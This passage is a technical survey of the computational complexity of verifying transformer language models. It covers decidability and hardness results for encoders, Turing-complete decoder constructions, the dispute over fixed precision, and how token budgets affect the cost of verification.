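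For arbitrary position encodings, the problem is still decidable if the position numbers also have to fit into $b$ bits. The numbers then either repeat with a period of at most $2^b$ or stay at the largest possible value. Sälzer and colleagues show that this version is NEXPTIME-hard, but they do not place it in NEXPTIME because the period can be exponential in $b$.

The hardness proof needs a small encoder that accepts only tilings of one exact, exponentially large size. With $b$-bit position numbers, the encoder can recognise when a text is too long. A repeating encoding would seemingly need a period as long as the text, which would make the encoder exponentially large. Sälzer and colleagues therefore have no matching lower bound for repeating encodings.

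### Networks that force a prompt to count

Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique-hard attention, where each position copies information only from the highest-scoring position. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. These transformers have no position encodings, but a mask can restrict each position to earlier ones. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts.

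These networks can't count by averaging, but they can reject every prompt that doesn't do the counting for them. For example, a network can require a four-digit binary number before each symbol:

$$0000\,a\,\#\;0001\,b\,\#\;0010\,a\,\#\;\dots\;1111\,b\,\#$$

Each "#" attends to the most recent earlier "#" and checks that the number has gone up by one. With $N$ digits, a network of size polynomial in $N$ can enforce rows of $2^N$ entries. After the last number, the count returns to zero and a new row begins. To compare an entry with the one in the same column of the previous row, the network attends to the most recent earlier entry with the same number.

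A row can therefore represent a tape with $2^N$ cells, and the number of rows is unlimited. If the Turing machine uses all its cells as a binary counter and stops only when every cell contains a 1, it needs at least $2^{2^N}$ steps. The shortest accepted text has to record every step, so it can be doubly exponentially longer than the network's description. For $N = 10$, it has more than $10^{308}$ tokens.

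Bergsträßer and colleagues show that exponential memory is always enough by translating each network into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes the order of symbols in a sequence ("every b comes directly after an a"). The formula can be exponentially larger than the network. Checking whether any text satisfies it takes memory polynomial in the formula's size, and hence exponential in the network's.

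A verifier can't avoid this difficulty by translating the network into a model that is easier to check. Both verification questions take only polynomial time for finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory. But for some of these networks, even the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the network.

### Why the bounds differ

Bergsträßer and colleagues' lower bound also holds at fixed precision. This seems to contradict the result for repeating encodings, where an encoder that accepts anything accepts a text of at most exponential length. The explanation is that the two kinds of network get different information about order:

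| Attention, at fixed precision | Information about order | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or averaging hard attention, no mask | Repeating position encoding | In NEXPTIME |
| Softmax or averaging hard attention, no mask | Any encoding of $b$-bit position numbers | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique-hard, rightmost of the tied positions | Mask that hides later tokens | EXPSPACE-complete |
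| Unique-hard, leftmost of the tied positions | Mask that hides later tokens | In NEXPTIME |

Without a mask, every position can attend to the whole text. Two identical tokens at the same point in the repeating encoding therefore get identical values in every layer, however far apart they are, and the deletion argument relies on this. With a mask, the two tokens can attend to different earlier texts, and the rightmost rule lets a network find the most recent match. The EXPSPACE-hardness proof uses this to link each entry to the previous row. With the same mask but a leftmost rule, the problem falls into NEXPTIME. Encoders with arbitrary position encodings can distinguish positions by their numbers, so the bounds for masked networks don't carry over to them directly.

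Current language models combine masks with softmax. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues prove that if two networks accept different sets of texts, some text of at most exponential length is accepted by only one of them, and that for some pairs the shortest such text is exponentially long. They obtain this bound from an equivalent class of counting programs. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add that if such a program accepts any text, it accepts one with a compressed description of polynomial size in the size of the program. The description can be short even when the text is exponentially long, as with "a" repeated $2^{100}$ times.

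The fixed-precision assumption matches the hardware, but it can understate what trained networks do on texts of ordinary length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) says there is evidence that transformers trained on short texts also handle longer ones on tasks such as deciding which of two tokens is more frequent. Solving that task at every length requires precision that grows with the length of the text.

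### The corrected claim

Fixed precision has to apply to the position numbers too. Otherwise, an encoding could assign position $i$ a single bit that is 1 if a given Turing machine has halted within $i$ steps and 0 if it hasn't. Each bit is computable, and every number in the network could have a fixed width. But an encoder that accepts whenever the last token's bit is 1 would accept some text if and only if the machine halts, so verification would be undecidable again.

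Allowing unlimited precision does not by itself make verification undecidable. Bergsträßer and colleagues' upper bound covers networks with arbitrary fractions as weights. Because unique-hard attention copies values instead of averaging them, the number of bits these networks need depends on their size, not on the length of the text.

Verification can therefore be undecidable even without decoding. For a single forward pass, this requires both prompts of unlimited length and precision that grows with the prompt, including the precision of the position numbers.

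## A transformer that runs a Turing machine token by token

A model that decodes can write the record of a computation itself instead of reading it from the prompt, so even a question about one short prompt can be undecidable. The proof comes from *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), which shows how to turn any Turing machine into a transformer that carries out the same computation by decoding, on inputs of any length.

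### One token for each step

A Turing machine overwrites the cells of its tape, but a decoder can't change a token after generating it. Instead of storing the tape, the construction therefore uses each token to record only what happened in one step, and the model computes the current cell's contents from the earlier tokens.

The following machine has two working states, A and B. Every cell starts with a 0, and the head starts at cell 0 in state A.

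| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 2, move right, go to B | write 2, move right, halt |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 2, move left, go to A | write 2, move left, go to A |

The head goes back and forth between cells 0 and 1, raising the number in each, until it finds a 2 in cell 0. A decoder can simulate this with tokens that contain the new state, the symbol written and the move, with +1 for right and −1 for left:

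| Token | Sum of earlier moves | Last earlier visit to that cell | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | B, 1, +1 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 0 | A, 1, −1 |
| 3 | 0 | token 1 | 1 | B, 2, +1 |
| 4 | 1 | token 2 | 1 | A, 2, −1 |
| 5 | 0 | token 3 | 2 | halt, 2, +1 |
| 6 | | | | stop |

To write each token, the forward pass does three things:

1. It adds up all earlier moves, which gives the head's current cell.
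2. It finds the last earlier token that the model wrote while the head was at this cell, and takes the symbol from it. If there is no such token, the cell still has its original content.
3. It looks up the state and the symbol in the machine's table and writes the result as the next token.

At token 5, for example, the moves add up to 0, which puts the head at cell 0 for the third time. The head wrote a 1 there at token 1 and replaced it with a 2 at token 3, so the lookup has to return token 3.

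The last of the three tasks is easy for a feed-forward network because the machine's table is finite. The network can use one neuron for each combination of state and symbol, six in total here, to detect that combination and trigger the corresponding table entry. The other two tasks need attention because they depend on the whole text.

Pérez and colleagues use a token that contains the symbol the head reads instead of the one it writes, so the network recalculates the written symbol from the machine's table. Their transformer has a separate encoder that reads the prompt. The simulated machine begins by moving across the whole input once, while the decoder copies each symbol from the encoder. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough to simulate any Turing machine.

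### How attention finds the last visit

Attention calculates averages, not sums. If it spreads its weight evenly over $n$ earlier tokens, the average of their moves is $c/n$, where $c$ is the tape head's current cell. The network must therefore compare positions that it has divided by different numbers. To make this comparison possible, Pérez and colleagues give each position $n$ the extra values $n$, $1/n$ and $1/n^2$.

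Let $c_j$ be the cell where the head was when the model wrote token $j$. The lookup gives this token the score

$$-\left|\frac{c-c_j}{n\,j}+\frac{1}{3n^2j^2}\right|.$$

Hard attention then picks the token with the highest score, the one whose expression between the bars is closest to zero. If the head was at a different cell, $c$ and $c_j$ differ by at least 1, and the expression is at least $2/(3n^2)$ away from zero. If it was at the same cell, the first fraction is zero and the second is at most $1/(3n^2)$. A token from the same cell therefore always scores higher than one from a different cell. If several tokens come from the same cell, the second fraction is smallest for the largest $j$, so hard attention picks the token from the most recent visit.

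In the example, the model has written four tokens and looks up cell 0 to write the fifth. The expression is about 0.021 away from zero for token 1, 0.120 for token 2, 0.002 for token 3 and 0.061 for token 4. Attention correctly picks token 3.

When the head reaches a new cell, no earlier token matches, and the formula picks the most recent token. The head moves at every step, so the most recent token can never come from the current cell. The network can therefore detect this case, and it treats the cell as blank.

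The formula also shows why longer runs need more precision. After a million tokens, the scores of two visits to the same cell can differ by only about $10^{-30}$. The number of bits required grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but no fixed number is enough for every run.

### The decoder-only version

Most current language models have no separate encoder. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) adapts the construction to a model that reads the prompt and its own output as one text. The prompt acts as a read-only input tape. The model writes one token per machine step, recording the state entered, the symbols written and the moves, as in the example. Once the machine halts, the model writes out the result, one token per symbol.

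They also wanted to avoid the extra position values. Transformers normally include layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a fixed length, so a value like $n$ can't grow without limit inside the network. Merrill and Sabharwal use this rescaling to compare head positions. Suppose the network calculates that the head is at cell 2, once after five tokens and once after nine. It gets $2/5$ in the first case and $2/9$ in the second. It can also obtain $1/5$ and $1/9$, by averaging a value that is 1 at a start marker and 0 everywhere else. It then forms the lists

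$$\left(\tfrac25,\ \tfrac15,\ -\tfrac25,\ -\tfrac15\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\tfrac29,\ \tfrac19,\ -\tfrac29,\ -\tfrac19\right).$$

Rescaled to length 1, both lists become $(2, 1, -2, -1)/\sqrt{10}$. Two lists rescaled this way have an inner product of exactly 1 if the head positions are equal and less than 1 if they differ, so attention can find matching positions. A second comparison of the same type favours the most recent match.

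This version needs log precision and a form of hard attention that divides its weight equally among tied positions. It also changes the architecture slightly, so that each position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and the network can apply layer normalisation to a selected part of its values. The theorem covers machines whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of the input. The result of Pérez and colleagues has no such limit and includes machines that run forever on some inputs, which the halting problem requires.

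### Deciding whether a token ever appears

Suppose an algorithm $V$ could determine, for every decoder and every prompt, whether greedy decoding ever produces the token X. We could then use it to solve the halting problem for any machine $M$ and input $w$:

1. Build the decoder that simulates $M$. A program can do this, because the construction gives explicit weights for any machine's table.
2. Add X to the vocabulary, and make the decoder write X directly after a token that contains the halting state, and nowhere else.
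3. Ask $V$ whether this decoder ever writes X when its prompt is $w$.

In the example, this would replace "stop" in the sixth row with X. The decoder writes X if and only if $M$ halts on $w$, so $V$ would decide the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so $V$ cannot exist.

The question remains undecidable if we allow only four layers, since the construction needs no more. It also remains undecidable if we fix the prompt and vary only the model, since it is already undecidable whether a machine halts on an empty tape. The same is true if we fix the model and vary only the prompt. Applying the construction to a universal Turing machine gives one network with fixed weights that can run any program in its prompt, and no general method can determine which prompts will eventually make it write X.

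### Other properties

A model that ends its chain of thought with an answer computes a function from prompts to answers. This function is undefined for prompts on which the model never finishes. Decoders can compute every computable function, so Rice's theorem applies to them. This means no algorithm can determine, for every decoder, whether any of its answers contains the password or whether it answers every addition problem correctly.

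The theorem doesn't cover events within the chain of thought, which is why the token X needed its own proof. That proof also works for many other events, provided that the simulation can avoid the event while the machine runs and the decoder can produce it once the machine halts. For example, it is also undecidable whether a model ever writes the same token twice in a row. We can give the simulated machine two copies of each state and let it alternate between them, so that consecutive tokens always differ while it runs, and have the decoder write some token twice in a row when the machine halts.

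The method fails for the decidable question "Does the model ever write more than 1,000 tokens?", because a long simulation can't avoid doing so.

Undecidable questions also differ in which answers an algorithm can confirm:

| Question | Decidable? | Answers that an algorithm can always confirm eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model write X within 1,000 tokens on this prompt? | Yes | "Yes" and "no" |
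| Does it ever write X on this prompt? | No | "Yes" |
| Does it ever write X on any prompt? | No | "Yes" |
| Does it finish on every prompt? | No | Neither |
| Do two models give the same answer to every prompt? | No | Neither |

The last question is at least as hard as the one before it. Suppose one model answers "done" immediately, and the other first runs a machine on the prompt and answers "done" if it halts. The two models agree on every prompt if and only if the machine halts on every prompt.

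A verifier can still prove that some models never write X. For example, it can check whether any text makes a single forward pass choose X. If none does, decoding can never produce X. This check never approves a model that can write X, but it rejects some models that never would. One is a decoder that simulates a machine that never halts. It chooses X after a text containing the halting state, but it never writes such a text.

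### What the construction assumes

The construction assumes that the model can attend to its entire history, that its numerical precision grows with the length of the run, and that it uses hard attention. Real systems don't fully meet these assumptions. The model needs its entire history because, at step one million, the Turing machine's head may return to a cell it last visited at step three. If the software has dropped the token from step three, the content of that cell is lost.

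The constructions also use hand-chosen weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the existence of such weights does not imply that training would produce them. As with the encoders that check tilings, trained models may be much easier to verify than these hand-built ones.

### Replacing hard attention with softmax

Softmax gives every token some weight, and in a long text these small weights add up. If one token scores 2 points higher than a million others, softmax gives it less than 0.001 percent of the attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies all scores by the logarithm of the text's length. The same token then gets more than 99.999 percent of the attention.

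Finding the last visit to a cell is still hard, because competing scores can be extremely close together. Jiang and colleagues avoid the lookup by instead simulating a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few counters. In each step, it checks which counters are zero and changes each counter by a fixed amount. Marvin Minsky's counter machines are as powerful as Turing machines, because one counter can store a whole tape's contents as a single large number.

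If each token represents one step of the counter machine, a counter's value is its starting value plus the sum of all changes so far. The order of the changes doesn't matter, so the model only has to count how often each type of token has occurred, which softmax attention can do by averaging.

Counting letters isn't enough to read an arbitrary prompt, though, since "ab" and "ba" contain the same letters. For models without position information, the proof covers only prompts that repeat a single letter or consist of blocks of different letters in a fixed order. Jiang and colleagues show that these models can't recognise palindromes. Relative position encodings, which adjust attention according to the positions of the two tokens, extend the proof to all prompts.

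The simulation is very slow because the machine has to change huge numbers in small steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares several constructions and finds that this one takes exponentially more steps than the Turing machine it simulates. It also needs precision that grows in proportion to the Turing machine's running time, rather than to the logarithm of that time. Speed does not affect decidability, because the simulation still halts if and only if the original machine does. The halting reduction therefore also works for softmax decoders of this kind.

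### Low precision with a time limit

Brösamle and Eckstein wanted a construction closer to real hardware, where numbers have 16 or even 8 bits. According to their analysis, rounding can break the earlier log-precision constructions at short context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers. They therefore keep the precision low and make the network larger, with depth and width that grow with the logarithm of a time limit they choose before building it.

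All the main internal values are −1, 0 or 1. The network stores a position as a list of binary digits, not as one precise number, so each position in a text of a million tokens takes about 20 digits. From time to time, the model writes the head's position into the text in binary. To find the head's current position, successive layers start from the last such entry and add the moves made since, one by one. Further layers use binary search to find the last visit to that cell. After each attention step, a small feed-forward network moves every value within 0.25 of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number, so rounding errors don't build up.

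They calculate that rounding the internal values and attention weights to the 16-bit format BF16 is accurate enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. They also wrote software that compiles a Turing machine into a working transformer, and checked the results on randomly generated machines. A transformer can therefore run a Turing machine by decoding in practice, at least when a program has constructed its weights for this purpose.

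To see whether trained models follow the same pattern, Brösamle and Eckstein taught small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for solving Sudokus. A six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens became unreliable well before that length. Adding two layers solved the problem, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This agrees with their theory, in which longer computations need larger networks. The evidence comes from only one task, though, and they stress that their theorems don't guarantee that a model can learn what it can express.

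To use this construction in the halting reduction, we would have to choose the time limit before building the decoder, without knowing how long the machine will run. A decoder built for a million steps can only show whether the machine halts within a million steps, which is decidable. The low-precision construction therefore shows that realistic arithmetic can support very long computations, but it does not show that verifying such models is undecidable.

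### The dispute over fixed precision

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a single transformer with fixed precision can't simulate every Turing machine, even with an unlimited chain of thought. For example, it can't evaluate arbitrarily long arithmetic expressions.

Their argument applies to prompts such as "1+1+1+…+1", where every additional "+1" changes the correct answer. The transformers they study use rotary position encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens by angles. The proof has four steps:

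1. With a fixed number of digits, the angles eventually repeat. Call the length of this cycle $C$.
2. Take a very long sum and add another $C$ copies of "+1". Each new token then has the same internal values, and the same apparent distance from the end, as a large number of earlier tokens.
3. The new tokens don't change the result of attention. Either their weights round to zero, or there are so many equal tokens that the sum in the softmax denominator exceeds the largest available number. In the second case, every weight becomes zero. With three decimal places and a maximum of 1,000, slightly more than a million such tokens are always enough.
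4. The model therefore writes the same first token for both sums. The two texts still look the same to it after this token, so it writes the same second token, and so on. It gives the same answer to both sums, and at least one answer is wrong.

The chain of thought can't help, because the model never writes anything that would distinguish the two prompts.

Pérez and colleagues had already concluded in 2021, by a different argument, that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing-complete. They had proved that a transformer without position information can't distinguish two texts if every symbol makes up the same share of both. At fixed precision, the position encoding has only finitely many values, so it has the same effect as a larger alphabet, and the same limit applies over that alphabet.

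The papers differ on what the earlier results cover. Qiao and colleagues describe much of the earlier work, including the constructions above, as limited to inputs of bounded length, with a different transformer for each length. This is true of Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, but Pérez and colleagues construct one network for inputs of every length. Its weights stay fixed while the number of bits in its calculations changes, so Qiao and colleagues may be counting it as a different model at each precision.

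| Construction or result | Attention | Bits per number | Same weights for every length? | Can it simulate every Turing machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Growing | Yes | Yes |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard, with ties shared | Growing | Yes | Proved for polynomial running time |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax with rescaled scores | Growing | Yes | Yes, with relative position encodings |
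| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Low, growing extremely slowly with the time limit | No | Only up to the time limit |
| Qiao and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Yes | No |

Qiao and colleagues also have negative results for exact arithmetic, and here the difference lies in the attention. In their transformers, the scores stay within fixed limits and no factor grows with the text. Each token's share of the attention therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the text. In a model with $L$ layers, changing one token out of $n$ changes the final scores by at most a constant times

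$$\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}.$$

With soft attention, the influence of a single token on the output approaches zero as the text grows. If the correct token has to beat all others by a fixed margin, the model will fail on long prompts where a single digit changes the answer. Hard attention avoids this limit because it can put all its weight on one token. Rescaling the attention scores by the logarithm of the length, as Jiang and colleagues do, also avoids it.

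Greedy decoding doesn't need a margin, since it picks the token with the highest score however small its lead. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether their exact-arithmetic transformers can be universal without further conditions. They prove that a randomised training procedure has zero probability of producing a model that simulates certain machines correctly on all inputs. Their proof assumes that training yields a continuous distribution of weights and that there are not too many acceptable chains of thought for each prompt. Suitable weights could still exist, so this result does not rule out undecidability for the class as a whole.

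### What fixed precision means for verification

For the fixed-precision transformers of Qiao and colleagues, decidability follows from their definitions. A class of models' inability to simulate every machine wouldn't be enough to guarantee it. Every internal value in these transformers comes from a finite set, and the position information repeats. Once enough tokens with the same values have accumulated, further copies no longer affect attention. A verifier can therefore summarise the text by counting the tokens of each kind up to a fixed limit.

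There are finitely many such summaries, and each one determines the next token under greedy decoding and the next summary. If the model never stops, some summary eventually occurs twice, and from then on the run repeats itself. The verifier can therefore determine whether X will ever appear on a given prompt by running the model until it stops or a summary repeats. There are far too many possible summaries for this to be practical, but the question is decidable. Unlimited decoding alone does not make it undecidable for these models, even though they keep their whole history.

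Undecidability returns when transformers have external memory. Qiao and colleagues show that fixed-precision transformers can simulate any Turing machine as part of an agent, a system that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools and storage. Their agent keeps the tape in memory. In each round, one model checks whether the machine has halted. If it hasn't, a tool extracts the symbols around the head, a second model works out the next step, and another tool writes the result back. The halting reduction applies to this system, so no algorithm can determine for every such agent whether it will ever write X to its memory.

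They also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations. On the longest expressions, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model. This supports the idea that dividing a calculation into small steps makes it more reliable. But these expressions are much too short to test the fixed-precision theorem, which concerns prompts long enough to exhaust the model's number format.

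## A decoder with a token budget

The halting reduction requires runs that may never end. Inference software normally prevents them by limiting the model to $T$ output tokens. The model can still attend to its whole history, but every run ends after at most $T$ forward passes. If prompts are also limited to $n$ tokens, there are finitely many possible transcripts. A verifier could in principle check them all, so every question about them is decidable.

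The limit on prompt length is necessary. Without it, verification is undecidable even with a budget of one token, because a single forward pass at log precision is enough to make it undecidable.

How expensive verification becomes depends on how much a model can compute with $T$ tokens.

### What a budget buys

Theorists express the budget as a function $t(n)$ of the prompt length $n$. $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens, up to a constant factor. Merrill and Sabharwal compared logarithmic, linear and polynomial budgets for log-precision transformers.

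For a prompt of a million tokens, a logarithmic budget is about twenty tokens, or a fixed multiple of that. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a decoder with this budget can only solve problems that a Turing machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter bound for softmax transformers, TC⁰, which also limits a single forward pass.

So few tokens add little because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only about a million chains of twenty tokens. A circuit can have a separate part for each chain, which checks whether the model would write that chain. The circuit then takes the answer from the part whose chain passes. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but the number of chains of logarithmic length is still polynomial in $n$. Any problem outside TC⁰ therefore needs more than logarithmically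 many tokens, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) also notes.

A linear budget, which allows one token for each token of the prompt, is enough to simulate any finite automaton. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the prompt lists $n$ swaps. The cups have 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can keep track of them. A transformer can do the same by writing down the current order after each swap. For each new token, attention retrieves the next swap from the prompt, and a feed-forward network looks up what that swap does to the last order written. One forward pass can't solve this problem for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, and few theorists expect the two to be equal.

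A linear budget also has limits. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a Turing machine can solve any problem a transformer solves within such a budget, using roughly quadratic time and linear memory. Context-free languages, which are defined by grammars with nested structure such as matching brackets, may need more time than that. The best general algorithm they cite for recognising these languages takes as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, for which the fastest known methods need about $n^{2.37}$ steps. If transformers could recognise every context-free language with a linear budget, simulating them would be a faster algorithm.

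With a quadratic budget, a transformer can determine whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. With polynomial budgets, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The upper limits in these results hold for any weights, including those of trained models, while the constructions rely on specific weights.

In *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) extend the pattern to exponential budgets and state that transformers with such budgets solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. They also tested two language models on 100 very hard trip-planning tasks. Extended thinking raised the number of tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved from 3 to 40 when the prompt contained a worked example of a systematic search, but from 0 to 4 when it contained only sample questions and answers. All the tasks had the same difficulty level, so the experiment can't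 show how the number of tokens needed grows with the size of the problem.

### Tokens and machine steps

These results rest on two simulations, one in each direction:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The first inclusion follows from the token-by-token construction, in which the model writes one token for each machine step.

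For the second inclusion, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a Turing machine that simulates the transformer. For every position, it stores a key, which attention uses to calculate scores, and a value, which attention averages. Each of the $n + t(n)$ passes adds one key and one value to the tapes and then reads every stored pair. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and a budget of 1,000 require at most 2,000 passes over 2,000 pairs, or 4 million calculations for each attention head. The numbers have only logarithmically many bits, so each calculation is short.

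A different simulation saves memory by storing only the tokens and recalculating everything else for each new token, reusing the same scratch space. It needs memory proportional to $t(n) + \log n$ but takes much longer.

If the prompt is no longer than the budget, these bounds put the computing power of $T$ tokens between about $T$ and about $T^2$ machine steps. Nobody knows where in this range the true value lies.

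### More tokens solve more problems

One might hope that a cleverer transformer could always do with fewer tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that this isn't so. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every budget $r(n) \geq n$ that meets some mild conditions,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

A decoder with the larger budget can solve every problem that one with the smaller budget can, and at least one more. The theorem holds when $r$ never decreases, grows without limit, has no extreme jumps and is easy enough to compute. Ordinary polynomials and exponentials meet these conditions. The theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture.

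The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which says that Turing machines can solve more problems if they get sufficiently more time. Together with the two simulations, this gives

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(r^3) \subsetneq \mathsf{TIME}(r^9) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(r^9).$$

So $n^9$ tokens solve more problems than $n$ tokens. This is a very coarse result, because the detour through Turing machines is expensive. (The cube is a simpler, slightly weaker bound than the square above.)

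To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues use padding, which means making a prompt longer without adding any information. Assume, for the sake of contradiction, that $n^{1.5}$ tokens solve no more problems than $n$ tokens. Take any problem that a decoder can solve with $n^2$ tokens, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, for which this decoder writes a million. Ignoring constant factors, the argument goes as follows:

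1. Add 10,000 stars to the prompt, which now has 11,000 tokens. A modified decoder ignores the stars and solves the problem as before. It still writes a million tokens, but relative to the longer prompt this is now within a budget of $n^{1.5}$, since $11{,}000^{1.5}$ is about 1.15 million.
2. By the assumption, some other decoder can solve the padded problem with a linear budget, which is 11,000 tokens.
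3. A third decoder starts from the original prompt, writes the 10,000 stars itself and then continues like the second decoder. It writes about 21,000 tokens in total. This is less than $1{,}000^{1.5}$, or about 31,600.

The same steps work for prompts of every length, so a decoder can solve no more problems with $n^2$ tokens than with $n^{1.5}$, and therefore no more than with $n$. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 2 to 3, then to 5 and then to 9. But a decoder can solve more problems with $n^9$ tokens than with $n$, so the assumption was wrong.

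Padding is an old technique, but it is awkward to apply to transformers because the stars are part of the text and would normally affect every average that attention computes. Le and colleagues add layers that hide the stars from the later tokens and copy the result at the last real token to the end of the padding. The third decoder also has to stop writing stars at the right moment, so they assume that the position encoding includes the prompt's length and the number of stars.

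The theorem implies that a verifier cannot always replace a decoder that writes $n^{1.5}$ tokens with one that gives the same answers in a fixed multiple of $n$ tokens, and then verify the shorter runs instead.

However, the theorem concerns only growth and implies little about any particular length. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the larger budget is only 15 percent larger for a prompt of a million tokens, and it becomes ten times larger only when the prompt reaches $10^{100}$ tokens. The proof also doesn't work for budgets smaller than the prompt, as when a model gives a short answer to a long document. Le and colleagues expect a similar hierarchy there but leave the question open.

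### What verification costs

The verifier must decide whether the model can write the token X within $T$ tokens. Its input is the network, the budget $T$, and either one prompt or a limit $n$ on prompt length. The following table is derived from the simulations above and standard facts about Turing machines, and is not a published theorem. It assumes log precision and a prompt limit written in unary.

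| Decoding | Prompts | $T$ in unary | $T$ in binary | No budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | One | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Greedy | All up to $n$ tokens | NP-complete, even for $T = 1$ | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Sampled, with a probability cut-off | One, or all up to $n$ tokens | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

With one prompt and greedy decoding, the verifier can run the model for $T$ tokens and look for X, which takes time polynomial in $T$ and the size of the network. The problem is therefore in P when $T$ is written in unary and in EXPTIME when it is in binary.

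Hardness follows by reduction from the problem of deciding whether a Turing machine halts on a given input within $T$ steps. This problem is P-complete if $T$ is written in unary and EXPTIME-complete if $T$ is written in binary. The decoder from the halting reduction writes X within $T + 1$ tokens if and only if the machine halts within $T$ steps.

In the binary case, the run can be exponentially long, so the reduction has to use the construction by Pérez and colleagues, which has no limit on the number of steps.

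**Many prompts, greedy decoding.** If $T$ is written in unary, the problem is in NP, because we can guess a prompt and check it by running the decoder for $T$ tokens.

The problem is hard even for $T = 1$. Sälzer and colleagues proved this for encoders, in which each position can attend to later tokens as well. Their tiling check should also work in a decoder if every tile looks back at the tile before it and the one above it. There is a more direct proof for decoders, though, which uses logical formulas such as

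$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3).$$

A prompt of three tokens can assign a truth value to each variable. For example, "1 0 1" makes $x_1$ and $x_3$ true and $x_2$ false. A decoder with two layers can check whether such an assignment makes the formula true:

1. In the first layer, a feed-forward network combines each token with its position. It sets one of six coordinates to 1, such as the one for "$x_2$ is false".
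2. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all positions. The three coordinates that apply to this prompt each become 1/3, and the other three stay at 0.
3. A feed-forward network then has one ReLU for each of the formula's three parts. The ReLU outputs 1 if none of the coordinates that would make this part true is positive, and 0 otherwise.
4. The score of X is 1/2, and the score of another token, "no", is the number of parts that failed. Greedy decoding therefore picks X exactly if every part is true.

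For "1 0 1", no part fails, so the decoder writes X. For "1 1 1", the last part fails, so the decoder writes "no". If a shorter prompt leads to X, the values it sets make the formula true whatever values the remaining variables take. Therefore, some prompt of up to three tokens leads to X if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

The same construction works for any formula in this form, and the network's size grows polynomially with the formula's. Since satisfiability is NP-complete, verification is NP-hard. Softmax attention can do the averaging, because equal scores produce equal weights. But the network has separate coordinates for every position, so this proof doesn't cover the exponentially long prompts that a limit written in binary allows.

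If $T$ is written in binary, the verifier can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of $k$ tokens, there are about $k^n$ prompts, and each run takes exponential time. The total time is still exponential, so the problem stays in EXPTIME. It is also EXPTIME-hard, because the simulated machine can ignore the prompt and start by writing a fixed input on its tape. The outcome is then the same for every prompt, so the question is as hard as it is for one prompt.

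If the prompt limit is also written in binary, trying every prompt would take too long, but the problem is in NEXPTIME because a nondeterministic machine can guess a prompt and run the model on it. If the tiling check carries over to decoders as described, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, even for $T = 1$.

When a decoder samples from the softmax without any cut-off, every text is possible, so the answer to "Can the model write X?" is always yes. As Kolaitis and Sengupta mention, software often restricts the candidates before drawing a token. For example, it might discard every token with a probability below 1 percent. The question is then whether any of the remaining runs contains X.

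Deciding whether some run within the token budget contains X is NP-hard even for one prompt. A decoder can give "0" and "1" a probability of almost 50 percent each until it has written a value for every variable in a formula, then check the formula and write X if those values satisfy it. Some run therefore contains X if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The problem is also in NP, because a verifier can guess a transcript and check each token.

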